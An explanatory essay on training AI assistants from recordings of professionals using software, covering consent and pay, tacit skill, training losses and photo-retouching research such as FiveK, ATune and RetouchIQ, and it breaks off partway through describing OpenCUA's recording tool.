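# Training AI on Records of Professionals Using Software: Consent, Pay and Whose Judgement Is Learned

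## What software records of professional work and how assistants learn from it

Many professionals now do most of their work in software: retouchers in photo editors, architects in drafting programs, programmers in code editors and doctors in hospital ordering systems. These programs can record what their users do, and companies train AI assistants on the records. Some assistants suggest the next edit or fill in a setting. Others, called computer-use agents, operate ordinary software through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Training on these records raises questions about consent and pay, and a less obvious question about whose idea of good work the assistant learns.

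### One wedding photograph

Suppose a retoucher is preparing a wedding photograph for the couple. A single wedding can leave 4,000 photos to choose from, according to *Behind the design*, Adobe's interview with the team that built a photo-sorting feature. Dozens of them may show the same kiss. She picks one frame, warms the colours, lifts the shadows, tries a stronger contrast, undoes it, and exports the file. Adobe's *Edit photos in the Develop module* explains that Lightroom Classic, the company's desktop photo editor, stores such edits as instructions. A history panel lists the steps.

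Photo-editing software could record which frame a photographer kept and which ones she passed over, every slider she moved and the value she set, the order and timing of her edits, the contrast change she tried and undid, and when she exported the image.

The software could not record why the retoucher edited the couple's picture as she did. The couple may have wanted it to match a faded print of somebody's parents. They or the retoucher may have disliked heavy retouching, or she may have had sixty more pictures to deliver by Friday. The brief, meaning what the client asked for, usually arrives outside the program, by email, by phone or in person. The software also doesn't record the ideas she rejected before touching a slider, or the couple's reaction when they open the file.

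Some of the record is also easy to lose. Lightroom Classic keeps the individual editing steps only in its catalogue, or database, according to *The History Panel, and Before & After View in Lightroom Classic* (2024), and the user can clear them. Lightroom Killer Tips, a site for photographers, adds that the program cannot write those steps into the metadata that accompanies a photo. That metadata can still include the final position of each slider.

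### Content and interaction traces

A photograph, a design file or a piece of source code is content, meaning the work itself. An interaction trace is a time-ordered record of what a person did in a program, such as clicks, keystrokes, settings and accepted suggestions, often with images of the screen. The distinction matters because a company's promise about one may not cover the other.

Adobe's documents treat usage data and content separately. Users who share usage data send Adobe a record of the features they use and the options they select, along with information about their documents "but not the content itself" (*Usage Data FAQ*, last updated in March 2026). Under a separate setting for content, Adobe may analyse files on its servers with machine learning unless the user opts out. A retoucher could therefore switch off the analysis of her photographs and still send Adobe a record of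 how she edits them. Adobe says it collects usage data to improve its products and personalise users' experiences, a description that neither mentions training an assistant nor clearly excludes it.

Some lessons require data on both the content of the work and how the user edited it. In an FAQ archived in 2017, Adobe described one user who makes beach photos vivid and another who gives wedding photos a soft light. A third user editing a beach or wedding photo would then get suggestions based on the first two users' edits. A system can learn this only if it has data on the subject of each photo as well as the edits. The FAQ listed files, activity logs and direct feedback as the material to learn from.

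Finished content alone may teach very little about how to edit. Imagen, which sells automatic photo editing, builds a photographer's profile from at least 2,000 edited photos and their slider settings. Imagen's *What is a Personal AI Profile?* explains that exported JPEGs don't work because every setting in them reads as zero. Even saved settings are a limited record, because they include the final values of the retoucher's adjustments but not the order in which the retoucher made them.

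### Skill that nobody has written down

Asking the retoucher for her rules is no substitute for the record. The standard explanation comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy. "There are things that we know but cannot tell," Polanyi (1962) wrote in *Tacit Knowing*, giving swimming and riding a bicycle as examples. A person can do either without being able to explain how she stays afloat or upright. The rider relies on many small sensations while she attends to her balance as a whole. Polanyi argued that we can report what we attend to but are unsure or quite ignorant of the particulars we rely on, and that a particular loses its meaning if we fix our attention on it alone.

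Tacit judgement here means skill that a practitioner uses but cannot fully put into words. A retoucher, for example, may see at once that a white dress looks too blue without being able to explain fully how. Adobe's engineers met a similar problem when they built their sorting tool. They had large sets of licensed images, but Adobe quotes them as saying, "Raw data doesn't teach a model how photographers actually make decisions", so they checked the model's output against selections from professional workflows. Even then the photographers differed, with one rejecting a child's funny face and another keeping it.

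Much of what a trace supplies is more mundane than this, though. *Work2Skill* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, gives the example of an employee who tells an agent to submit her reimbursement. The agent still has to find out where in the company's systems the claim goes, what proof of payment it needs and what to check before sending it. Any colleague could explain these things, but the request leaves them out. The study's recorder captures screen video, mouse and keyboard events and, where available, the names and roles of the buttons on screen. An AI agent then inspects the recording and writes a text procedure for other agents to follow, with no change to their underlying models. Across four models, the procedures raised average scores by 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100 on one set of office and everyday tasks. People had demonstrated those same tasks for the recorder, so the gains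 are weaker evidence about new work. Because the procedures are text, they can fill gaps in a manual but can pass on only knowledge that can be put into words, which presumably excludes tacit judgement in Polanyi's sense.

Developers may need fewer recordings when the software has a good manual. *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026) takes this approach, with the stated aim of reducing the human demonstrations an agent requires. An agent can learn from a photo editor's manual what the contrast slider does, but not how much contrast a particular picture needs.

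### From interviews to usage logs

Attempts to put professional skill into software predate machine learning on traces. In the 1980s the main method was the expert system, a program that applied explicit rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, do this". *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reviewed several such projects. The best known, R1, checked customers' computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and worked out which parts were missing. Its first prototype had roughly 750 rules. After more than 50 person-years of work, it had about 3,500 and handled over 97 percent of the orders for one line of machines.

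Bobrow and colleagues preferred watching experts to asking them, because an expert who solves a real case in front of the engineer reveals knowledge that a description of the method leaves out. In a Xerox project on copier design, the engineers wrote the experts' knowledge into a long document and then tried to solve new problems by following it to the letter, which exposed steps the experts had been applying without mentioning them. Yet Bobrow and colleagues also required that a suitable expert be able to explain what he or she was doing, which rules out the tacit skill Polanyi had in mind. The work of extracting knowledge from experts became known as the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. It is the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous, according to *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the website of Tom Gruber, who wrote his doctorate on the problem.

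According to the 1986 review, the oil-services company Schlumberger built a program to interpret measurements of tilted rock in boreholes, and took its first rules from a single expert. Late in development, the team discovered that he worked very differently from a number of others in the field, so they had chosen his style over theirs without intending to.

Usage logs offered a way round the interview. Around 2000 Frank Linton and a co-author, Schaefer, built OWL, a system for Microsoft Office that compared how often a person used each command with the average across the organisation, and then advised using some commands more and others less. Li, Matejka and colleagues (2014), in *Deploying CommunityCommands*, point to the assumption underneath: everyone in the organisation ought to use the software in the same way. Their own system, for the drafting program AutoCAD, tried to drop that assumption.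 Each log entry was minimal, consisting of a user number, a command number and a time. From these entries the system computed how characteristic command $i$ was of user $j$:

$$\text{rating}_{ij} = \frac{n_{ij}}{\sum_k n_{kj}} \times \log\frac{\text{number of users}}{\text{number of users who use command } i}$$

$n_{ij}$ counts how often the user ran the command, so the first factor is the command's share of all the commands that user ran. The second factor is zero for a command that everybody uses, so such a command scores zero however often the user runs it. If a command makes up 2 percent of one drafter's activity and only one user in a hundred uses it, it scores 0.02 × log 100, or about 0.09. The system then looked for commands with similar patterns of use and suggested those the drafter had not tried.

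In *CommunityCommands* (2009), Matejka and colleagues tested command suggestions with professional users over three months and counted 2.1 times as many good suggestions as existing techniques gave. About 1,100 people installed the public version within a year. To protect privacy, the company sent a table of command similarities to each user's computer, which worked out the suggestions locally, so people could get suggestions without uploading any of their own data. The usage log still measured only habit, so it could not distinguish a command that improved a drawing from one that people ran because their office had always done so.

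These recommenders used records of practitioners' work to advise them, and recent research continues this approach. *The Invisible Mentor* (2025) describes a tool that analyzes screen recordings and suggests better workflows. Participants rated its suggestions as more useful for this than those of a prompt-based assistant. Training an assistant on the same kind of record aims instead to create a model that does all or part of the work.

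### Three ways to train on a trace

The plainest is imitation learning, which trains a model to predict the action a person took in a given situation. *OpenCUA* (2025), an open project on computer-use agents, shows the form of the data: an instruction, followed by a chain of pairs, each consisting of a screenshot and the mouse or keyboard action that came next. Write $s_i$ for the situation at step $i$, $a_i$ for what the person did, and $p(a_i \mid s_i)$ for the probability the model gave to that action beforehand. Training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

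$$L = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i)$$

For each step in the record, the formula takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the step the person actually took, flips the sign, and adds the result to a total. A step the model predicted with certainty adds nothing, one it gave even odds adds 0.69, and one it gave a 1 in 100 chance adds 4.6. A lower total means the model gave higher probabilities to the practitioner's steps overall.

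For quantities on a scale, such as a slider setting, developers often measure a model's error as the squared distance between the predicted and the actual value. *Ratatouille* (Han, Vanniasinghe and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure for a robot that learns from a human driver. A model trained this way can learn an average of different people's tastes. If half the retouchers in a dataset set the colour temperature of one kind of picture to 5,000 and half to 6,000, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 5,500, which none of them chose.

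Neither formula has a term for what the couple wants. Han and colleagues remark that the goal of the task enters only implicitly, through the demonstrated behaviour. The missing brief makes predictions worse here too. If three couples in ten ask for black and white and nothing on the screen shows which three, the model can do no better than give black and white a probability of 0.3 every time. Textbooks call such a problem partially observable, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) warns of a performance gap from the missing information. Adding recent history to the input can narrow the gap, but only if that history indicates what the couple asked for.

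A trace can also show that somebody preferred one result to another. Suppose an assistant drafts an email $y$ in a context $x$, and the user edits it into $y'$. A reward model is a model that learns to score outputs from such pairs. Under the usual assumption, the score $r$ relates to preference like this:

$$P(y' \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y') - r(x,y))}}$$

Two outputs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen, and an output that scores two points higher than another will be chosen over it with a probability of about 0.88. The developer adjusts the scores until they fit the recorded choices, then trains another model to produce outputs that score highly.

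One log can serve several training methods. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) uses the same edits as examples to imitate, as pairs of better and worse responses, and as a penalty based on how much text the user changed. Imitation copies the edited version even if the user only partly fixed the draft, whereas comparison requires only that the edit improved it. In tests with simulated users, a combination of methods did better than methods that relied on one kind of feedback. The paper treats a good response as, roughly, one the user would leave alone, and expects edits of reasonable quality because the user has a stake in the result. That is fair for a person writing her own email, but a retoucher edits for somebody else and leaves alone what she is willing to deliver.

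The third method is reinforcement learning, in which a model acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat what earned a high one. The reward can come from an acceptance signal: whether the user kept, changed or rejected a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version for Cursor, a code editor that predicts a programmer's next edit. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

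$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should speak up only when it expects acceptance at least a quarter of the time. Cursor's staff picked that threshold. The programmers supply the verdicts, and the company decides what a verdict is worth.

Verdicts of this kind are easy to collect in large numbers but imprecise. A programmer may accept a suggestion because it is right or because it is close enough to fix. Some companies also evaluate the practitioner's judgement. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a system that classifies senior engineers' replies to a coding assistant as implicit praise or blame, and separately records whether the engineer was being fair. The system can mark an objection as unreasonable if the assistant followed its instructions correctly.

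### The parties and their terms

Four parties have an interest in a trace. The practitioner is the professional whose actions the software records. The client is the person the work is for, such as a couple being photographed, a patient, or someone who commissioned a design. There is often also an employer, such as a photo studio or a hospital, which may own the work and decide how fast it must be done. The tool maker supplies the software and can record its use. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a software firm records its own programmers in an editor it makes.

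Somebody has to authorise the recording, and there are four usual ways:

- Opt-in: nothing happens until the person agrees. AutoCAD's installer asked users whether they wanted to join the programme that collected their command histories, and they could leave it later.
- Opt-out: use goes on until the person objects, as with Adobe's analysis of content on its servers.
- Condition of employment: the employer records its staff as part of the job, and the alternative to accepting may be to work elsewhere.
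- Paid contract: a company hires practitioners to do tasks while a recorder runs, for an agreed fee.

Actual terms can be more complicated. Adobe's test versions always send usage data, so people who join a test cannot opt out, but Adobe receives no desktop usage data from business accounts. Whether any of these terms would count as valid consent in law is a separate question.

Payment only loosely follows the same divisions. A paid contract sets a price for the trace. In the other arrangements, the trace is usually a by-product of work that someone has already paid for, or of software that the practitioner pays to use. Misra and colleagues see this as an advantage of user edits, because annotators who compare outputs are often paid, whereas users make edits for free in the course of their own work.

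Each of the cases that follow, from photo retouching to Meta's recording of its own staff, faces the same questions:

1. Whose judgement does the model learn? It may be one practitioner's, an average of many, or that of whoever designed the reward.
2. Who agreed to the recording, on what terms, and who was paid?
3. Whom does the result serve? An assistant that makes a retoucher's evening shorter may or may not give the couple a better picture, and a trace, which holds actions without motives, does not reveal which of the two she was working for.

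## Photo retouching and the taste of one retoucher

Research on automatic photo retouching still relies on FiveK, a dataset that researchers at MIT and Adobe published in 2011. It contains 5,000 photographs and five people's edits of each. Most models trained on it learn to copy only one of the five, a photography student whom later papers call "expert C".

### Five students, 5,000 photographs

In *Learning Photographic Global Tonal Adjustment*, Bychkovsky, Paris and colleagues (2011) wanted a program to learn from examples how to adjust a photograph's tones. The automatic tools in photo editors at the time seemed to follow simple rules, such as stretching the tones until the darkest point was black and the brightest was white. The program needed pairs of photographs from before and after a person edited them, but no large collection of such pairs existed. The researchers gathered 5,000 pictures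 in raw format, which keeps everything the camera's sensor recorded, and hired five photography students from an art school. Each student adjusted all 5,000 in Lightroom, which took several weeks.

This is one of the simpler cases for consent and pay. The students were paid to make the examples, and nobody recorded them while they were doing something else. The researchers also thanked five people by name for their "incredible patience".

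The students had very little guidance, though. The researchers asked for visually pleasing results, "akin to a postcard", and no client had commissioned the pictures, so the students decided the rest by their own taste. Retoucher A gave one photograph a sunset mood, while Retoucher E gave it plain daylight.

Bychkovsky and colleagues measured such differences on a colour scale called CIE-Lab, designed so that pairs of colours the same distance apart look roughly equally different. Black and white are 100 units apart, and the smallest difference a person notices is about 2.3 units. Two students' versions of the same photograph differed by 3.3 units on average, just above what a viewer would notice, and by as much as 23.5, about ten times the smallest noticeable difference.

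*Neural Color Operators for Sequential Image Retouching* (2022) notes that FiveK also includes a Lightroom catalogue of the students' settings. These are the final values, not a full record of the students' actions in the software.

### How a student became "expert C"

To test their methods, the researchers chose to predict the edits of Retoucher C, who had ranked high when viewers judged the students' versions of some of the photographs. On new photographs, their best model, trained on C's edits, set a brightness that differed from C's by 4.7 units, or about twice the just-noticeable difference. The unedited photographs differed from C's versions by 16.3 units.

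Later researchers kept choosing C and described C's credentials more generously. *Supervised and Unsupervised Learning of Parameterized Color Enhancement* (2020) credits C with the highest score from viewers, where the 2011 paper reports only a high ranking, and calls training on C "common practice". *Cascade Luminance and Chrominance for Image Retouching* (2022) calls all five students "retouching experts" and cites nine earlier methods that used C. *Image Enhancement Based on Pigment Representation* (2025) still uses C's version as the ground truth, the correct answer against which researchers mark a model. Some captions in the 2011 paper already read "expert rendition", and Frédo Durand, one of the dataset's makers, now describes the students as "five expert artists" in *Datasets*, part of an online book.

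The students may well have been good. Plohotnuk, Panshin and colleagues (2025) point out in *DEAR* that no information survives about the students' relative skill or taste. To gather some evidence, the researchers recruited 13,648 people online to compare the five students' versions and an automatic one from Photoshop, two at a time. Among the students, E's versions won 57.9 percent of their comparisons, C's 57.2, D's 52.1, A's 50.1 and B's 43.7.

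C was therefore a reasonable choice, but E would have been at least as good. A model that reproduced E's version of every picture would please these viewers about as much as one that reproduced C's, but it would lose marks on the standard test wherever E and C disagreed.

A decade after FiveK, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2021) bought raw portraits from photographers, studios and picture websites for *PPR10K*, and kept 11,161 of them. They hired three retouchers, each with more than five years in the trade, and a fourth expert who checked the results and sent work back for correction. Each retoucher had to meet the standards of a portrait studio, please "the perception of common people", and give all the pictures from one session a consistent look. This brief was much more detailed than FiveK's postcard brief, but it still came from researchers. The people in the portraits had no say in it,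 and the retouchers had to imagine what "common people" would like.

The dataset offers three sets of targets, and Liang and colleagues trained separate models on each. They also tried models trained on FiveK. One design missed the first professional's colours by 13.8 units when trained on FiveK and by 7.0 when trained on that professional's own edits. Some of the improvement must come from training on portraits, because FiveK has few, so the drop overstates how much of the gap was due to taste.

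### What a model does with two tastes

Researchers could have trained on all five students at once, but the students' edits contradict each other. Suppose two retouchers work on the same photograph. One sets exposure to +1.0, which doubles the light, and the other sets it to −0.2, which darkens the picture slightly. Under squared-error training, which pulls a model towards the average as in the colour-temperature example, a prediction of $x$ has this cost:

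$$E(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x - 1.0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x + 0.2)^2$$

The cost is lowest at $x = 0.4$, where it equals 0.36. Copying either retoucher exactly costs 0.72, twice as much.

The compromise may look fine for a single slider, but it is riskier when several settings work together. The student who gave a picture a sunset mood and the one who gave it daylight each had a coherent idea, but the average of their edits could well convey neither.

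A model trained on likelihood, the logarithmic measure used in imitation learning, can avoid the compromise. Here it does best by giving each retoucher's setting a probability of one half. Assigning 90 percent to the first retoucher's setting would raise its average loss from 0.69 to 1.20. But the model must be able to represent two separate peaks. If it can represent only one bell curve of fixed width, the best fit is again centred on +0.4.

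Even a model that has learned the mix correctly has to pick a setting for each picture. If it picks at random each time, some frames from a wedding will come out bright and others dark. With two equally likely retouchers, the chance that ten frames all follow the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 512. A studio would reject the set as inconsistent, a problem PPR10K's retouchers had to avoid.

Training on retoucher C alone removes the conflict. Each photograph then has one exposure that counts as correct, so the model can be precise and consistent. But nothing about the photographs makes C's exposure the right one. The researchers settled the disagreement by choosing one retoucher, and everyone who uses a model trained this way gets that retoucher's taste.

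### One person's style from a few examples

The 2011 paper already contained a remedy, which Bychkovsky and colleagues named difference learning. Nobody with a business to run will retouch 5,000 pictures to teach a program, so the method borrows most of what it needs from a reference retoucher who has done so. For a new photograph it first predicts the reference retoucher's adjustment $r$. It then predicts an offset $o$, the amount by which the new user tends to depart from the reference on similar pictures, and applies

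$$\text{adjustment} = r + o$$

If the reference retoucher would probably set exposure to +0.5, and the new user has been setting it about 0.3 lower on similar pictures, the prediction is +0.2. The real system worked with whole brightness curves, but the arithmetic is the same.

In the main test, E was the reference retoucher and C was treated as a newcomer. Three randomly chosen photographs edited by C were enough, on average, for the system to predict C's edits better than by assuming C would edit as E would. Two were enough if the system could choose which photographs C edited. E and C already had similar habits, and the researchers concede that other pairs might need more examples. The method also handled only tone, whereas Imagen's commercial profiles cover far more settings and need at least 2,000 edited photographs.

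*Content-Adaptive Image Retouching Guided by Attribute-Based Text Representation* (2025) uses FiveK student C's edits as the target in one test. In another, it treats each of the five students as a separate user whose style the model should be able to reproduce.

A model can also learn a style from someone who has never retouched a photo. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Photographic Style from Pairwise User Preferences*, asked 767 users which of two versions of a picture they preferred, about 70 times each. The average participant finished in under twelve minutes. The versions came from several sources, including FiveK's students, different phone cameras and image generators. On the FiveK pictures, which were only a small part of the dataset, participants chose E's version 69 percent of the time it appeared and C's 59 percent.

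The researchers then trained models to retouch pictures to each user's liking. In a test with 21 people, the retouched pictures beat the versions that users had rejected in 70 to 80 percent of comparisons. The models could learn tastes that depend on what a picture shows. For one user, a model darkened buildings and landscapes but brightened food. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a single session gives only a snapshot of a user's taste, and that the same picture looks different on different screens.

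This approach lets the model learn the judgement of anyone who can compare two pictures, not just a retoucher's. A couple could in principle teach a program what they like before their retoucher opens the files. The study did not try this, and its participants judged pictures that nobody had made for them.

It is unclear how much individual taste there is for a model to learn. For *PALATE*, a project at the photo-app company Meitu, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2026) had 25 volunteers rank PPR10K's three professional versions of 1,000 portraits. A single shared model correctly predicted 71.8 percent of choices by volunteers it had not trained on. Grouping people by taste raised this to 72.8 percent, and fine-tuning on 50 rankings from the individual added about a tenth of a percentage point.

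That result is limited evidence for a common taste, because the test had only six volunteers. They also chose among three versions by professionals who had all followed the same brief, which left little room for unusual preferences to show. Plohotnuk and colleagues used a simple model to predict the choices of their most active voter, who cast 7,678 votes. It was right 71 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the majority's choices. The gap could come from a distinctive taste or from inconsistent voting, since combining 25 people's votes cancels out much of any one person's carelessness.

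### Ten million photographs and no retoucher

All of these methods need someone to edit or compare pictures specifically for training. In November 2026, three Adobe researchers described a system that learns retouching without such work (Goyal, Ruiz and Meisami, *ATune*, 2026). They trained it on 10 million photographs from a licensed commercial stock collection, none paired with an unedited original.

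They made the pairs themselves by damaging good pictures. The program takes a finished photograph and produces five worse copies, each with two or three faults such as wrong exposure, weak contrast, a colour cast or haze. It measures 13 attributes of every copy, including brightness, contrast and sharpness, and the model learns how those numbers must change to get back to the original. For a new photograph, the model sets a target for each attribute. A search procedure then moves the sliders of RawTherapee, an open-source photo editor, and checks the result up to 50 times until the picture comes close to the targets. The user receives a list of the slider settings, though the model was not trained on any person's slider settings.

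Goyal and colleagues paid 157 raters on a crowdsourcing platform US$15 for each session of 60 comparisons between ATune's edit of a photograph and another method's. For each pair, the raters said which edit was better or that the two were about the same, and they gave 9,253 answers. Two of the other methods were general-purpose AI models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which were given the same photograph and set the same editor's sliders in one attempt. The other two had been trained on expert edits, one on C's edits in FiveK and one on PPR10K, and each was compared with ATune on photographs from the same dataset.

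| ATune compared with | Votes for ATune, ties left out | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained on expert edits | 46.3% | 41.5–51.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.5% | 46.8–54.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3% | 50.3–58.3% |

The first row is the most relevant to the value of recorded skill. Raters leaned towards the models that had copied experts, but the interval includes 50 percent, so they may have had no preference. It also includes a loss of more than eight points, so the study doesn't establish that the two are equal. Years of research on expert edits produced a small advantage at most, even under conditions that favoured the experts.

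Raters chose ATune's edits nearly as often as those of the rival model trained on C's edits, although ATune's were no closer to C's than the unedited photographs were. On a later version of the colour scale, the unedited FiveK photographs were 10.7 units from C's edits, ATune's versions were 10.8 units away, and the rival's were 8.8 units away. The standard test of the past decade would therefore show no improvement from ATune.

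So a developer who wants to please strangers seems to need little or no record of how retouchers work. Plohotnuk and colleagues found similar evidence when they tried to predict which of two FiveK versions most viewers would prefer. A model given only the pictures was right 81 percent of the time, and adding the students' Lightroom settings did not help.

ATune doesn't adapt to a particular retoucher's taste. Its one control sets how high a quality score to aim for. A photographer can change the sliders afterwards, but she can't tell the model that she likes deep shadows. Learning her taste would require her edits or choices, and the work on difference learning suggests that a modest sample might be enough. Her style can also be worth money, since some photographers sell theirs. None of these methods used the detailed part of an interaction trace, such as the order of the edits or the changes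 a retoucher undid. Researchers have made a lot of progress without such detail, but that doesn't show it is useless.

### The taste in a stock collection

ATune still depends on people's taste, even without the experts. Somebody shot, selected and presumably edited each of those 10 million photographs, and the model treats the finished picture as the goal. A stock collection sells to buyers its photographers never meet, so it probably favours a clean, widely acceptable look, similar to the postcard of 2011. Goyal and colleagues do not name the collection, so it is unclear whether its photographers knew about this use or earned anything from it. The only payment for judgement that the paper describes is the raters' fee.

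Automatic quality scores also shaped the system. They come from programs that rate a picture without comparing it to a correct version, usually after training on people's ratings. Scores from one program, Q-Align, guided the choice of training photographs. Scores from another, LIQE, define the quality level that the user can set. The highest level used in the tests corresponds to a picture that scores as well as the top 1 percent of the collection.

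Such scores measure style poorly. Many came from research on technical faults like blur and compression, whereas two retouchers' versions may be equally free of faults and differ only in mood. When Plohotnuk and colleagues tested LIQE on the FiveK versions, it picked the majority's favourite 73 percent of the time, and a crude measure of how much neighbouring pixels differ did just as well. Wang and colleagues tried eight existing scoring programs on PPR10K's portraits, and only one did better than chance.

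In the ATune study, eight of nine automatic scores favoured ATune over the models trained on expert edits, although the raters leaned the other way. Sharpness seems to be part of the reason. In the third of those pairs where ATune had sharpened most relative to its rival, most of the scores favoured ATune 92 percent of the time, while raters split evenly. Goyal and colleagues ran this analysis after seeing the votes, so the explanation is tentative. Q-Align matched the raters best, agreeing with their majority on 64 percent of pairs. A single rater agreed with the majority of the others on only 67 percent, so Q-Align came close to a typical rater, but the raters often disagreed among themselves.

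The averaging problem also returns when ATune chooses an edit. Because many different edits can improve a photograph, ATune predicts a range of possible changes, using a mix of five bell curves that can represent several distinct solutions. To make an edit, it takes the median of the predicted change for each attribute. If the good solutions fall into two equal groups, at +1.0 and −0.2, the median can land at +0.4 again.

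Raters answered "Which image is better?" about strangers' photographs, with no brief to judge them against. A couple who ask for their wedding picture to match a faded family print want low contrast, weak colour and perhaps a little haze, all of which ATune learned to remove as faults.

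## Recorded edits and clicks without the reasons behind them

An assistant that edits photographs on request has to learn from examples that pair a request with the edits that fulfilled it, but recordings usually lack the request. Two research projects, one on retouching and one on general computer use, filled such gaps by having a second AI model look at the recordings and write the missing reasons. This produced a better assistant in both projects, but neither reports asking the people in the recordings whether those were their actual reasons.

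### Guessing what the user wanted

*RetouchIQ* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a retouching assistant from Adobe Research and the University of California, Santa Barbara. When a user asks for a moody seascape, for example, the model generates a passage of reasoning and a list of settings, such as exposure +0.9 and contrast −30, which Lightroom applies.

The training data began with real users' photographs before and after editing, together with the editing steps. According to the paper, all of these users had given the required permissions. Wu and colleagues do not explain how they asked for permission, what the users thought they were agreeing to, or whether anyone was paid. They also do not describe the users as professionals, so the group may include working retouchers, hobbyists and casual users.

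A complete training example also needed a goal in words and a line of reasoning from that goal to the settings. The records lacked both, so GLM-4.5V, a model that handles images and text, generated them from the original photograph, the finished one and the editing steps. It first wrote down what the user had presumably wanted, then the reasoning that would lead from that goal to those steps. A filter removed examples where the intention was unclear or the goal and reasoning disagreed. The final set had 190,000 pairs of images and instructions, with three wordings of the instruction for each photograph.

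The filter could catch GLM-4.5V contradicting itself. It had no way to catch a goal that was consistent, plausible and wrong.

Suppose the wedding retoucher lowers the contrast and warms the colours so that the picture will match a faded family print. The annotating model sees only a soft, warm picture. Call "give it a vintage look" $g_1$, "match the print" $g_2$ and the recorded edit $e$. The odds between the two goals are then

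$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid e)}{P(g_2 \mid e)} = \frac{P(e \mid g_1)}{P(e \mid g_2)} \times \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

If both goals would lead to the same edit, the first fraction on the right is 1 and the recording cannot distinguish them. The answer then depends entirely on how common each goal is in general. If people ask for a vintage look fifty times as often as they ask to match a print, "vintage look" is the sensible guess, but it is wrong for this couple. GLM-4.5V does not work through this formula, but any annotator who sees only the edit has the same problem. Unusual goals, which often come from a particular client, are the most likely to be lost.

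### Why the user's edit always wins

Wu and colleagues first trained a model of about 7 billion parameters by imitation, using the logarithmic loss described earlier. The model had to predict the reasoning as well as the settings. A passage of reasoning is much longer than a list of slider values, so this stage probably trained the model mostly to reproduce GLM-4.5V's prose.

The next step was reinforcement learning, which needs a reward. Earlier systems rewarded a model for how closely its edit matched the user's finished picture, pixel by pixel. Wu and colleagues object that a request for an autumn mood has many good answers, so closeness to one of them is a poor measure. They trained a reward model that first lists what a successful edit of the given photograph should show, then scores the edit.

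The researchers trained the reward model on pairs of edits, each consisting of a user's own edit and a weakened copy with several settings missing or wrong. An AI model guided the changes so that the copy stayed plausible. GLM-4.5V scored both versions, and the researchers kept only the annotations that scored the user's version higher. They made 10,000 such examples.

The weakened copies were too simple, since many differed from the original edit only in exposure or colour temperature. In a second stage, the researchers replaced them with the assistant's own attempts. The reward model received one point whenever it scored the user's edit above the assistant's, and none otherwise. The researchers trained the two models in turn, so that each improved against the other.

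This assumes that the user's finished edit is good and that it fits the goal GLM-4.5V inferred. The first assumption fails if the user was careless or in a hurry, and the second if GLM-4.5V inferred the wrong goal. In that second case, the assistant, working to the written goal, may serve it better than a user who never had that goal, and the training then penalises the reward model for correctly rating the assistant's work higher.

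The method also fits poorly with its own premise. Wu and colleagues reject the idea of a single correct edit, yet they train the reward model to rank one particular edit first every time. This shortcut is reasonable while the assistant is weak, but as the assistant improves, more of its attempts will deserve to rank at least as high as that edit.

### A judge that had already helped with the training

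The researchers took 300 test examples from real users' editing histories. The histories contained no instructions, so these were presumably inferred as well. GLM-4.5V graded the results.

One rival, *JarvisArt* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025), was a similar Lightroom assistant that had been built from edits no person made by hand. A model proposed presets, which are saved bundles of settings, and Lightroom applied them to produce five candidates for each photograph. People only picked the best-looking results. Models then wrote the users' requests, some in a beginner's voice and some in a professional's, and finally wrote reasoning meant to simulate a human artist's.

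| System | Improving quality | Changing style | Local edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetouchIQ, full training | 7.51 | 7.31 | 6.65 |
| RetouchIQ, conventional reward | 6.87 | 7.04 | 6.51 |
| RetouchIQ, imitation only | 6.69 | 7.00 | 6.40 |
| JarvisArt | 6.90 | 7.13 | 6.42 |
| GPT-5, without special training | 6.62 | 6.82 | 6.47 |

These are GLM-4.5V's overall scores, and higher is better. The full system scored highest in every column, although JarvisArt beat it on a few narrower measures, such as how well a style change matched the request (7.39 against 7.29). RetouchIQ's lead over the best rival on FiveK was slight. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5 with much stronger models, so the last row is out of date.

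GLM-4.5V is a poor choice of judge here because it had already written the goals and reasoning for the training data and scored the examples for the reward model. An assistant that had learned GLM-4.5V's preferences would score well on this test even if no user liked its pictures. Wu and colleagues report no human raters.

Wu and colleagues also measured how far each result was from the picture the user had actually made, which provides a partly independent check, although they consider the measure unreliable. Compared with imitation alone, the full training reduced that distance from 35.0 to 31.4 for quality and from 38.8 to 34.1 for style, but increased it slightly, from 26.4 to 27.0, for local edits. By this measure, the reward model brought the assistant's results closer to those of real users in two of the three groups.

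The table also gives little evidence that real edits helped much by themselves. RetouchIQ scored about the same as JarvisArt when both used a conventional reward. The comparison is loose because the systems differ in other ways, but if users' own edits carried a lot of skill that presets lack, one would expect RetouchIQ to score at least somewhat higher.

### From mouse movements to 22,625 tasks

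*OpenCUA*, the open project on computer-use agents, started with more information than Adobe's researchers had, because its annotators recorded tasks on purpose and wrote a sentence about the goal of each. The recordings still lacked the thinking behind the individual steps.

The recording tool runs in the background on the annotator's own computer. It captures video of the screen, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree, a structured description of the buttons and text on display. A typical task produces thousands of these signals, far too many to train on, so software compresses them by fixed rules:

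- It keeps only the start and end of a mouse movement, as part of the click or drag that follows.
- It adds consecutive turns of the scroll wheel together into one scroll.
- It joins single key presses into typed text, and combinations such as Ctrl and C into one shortcut.

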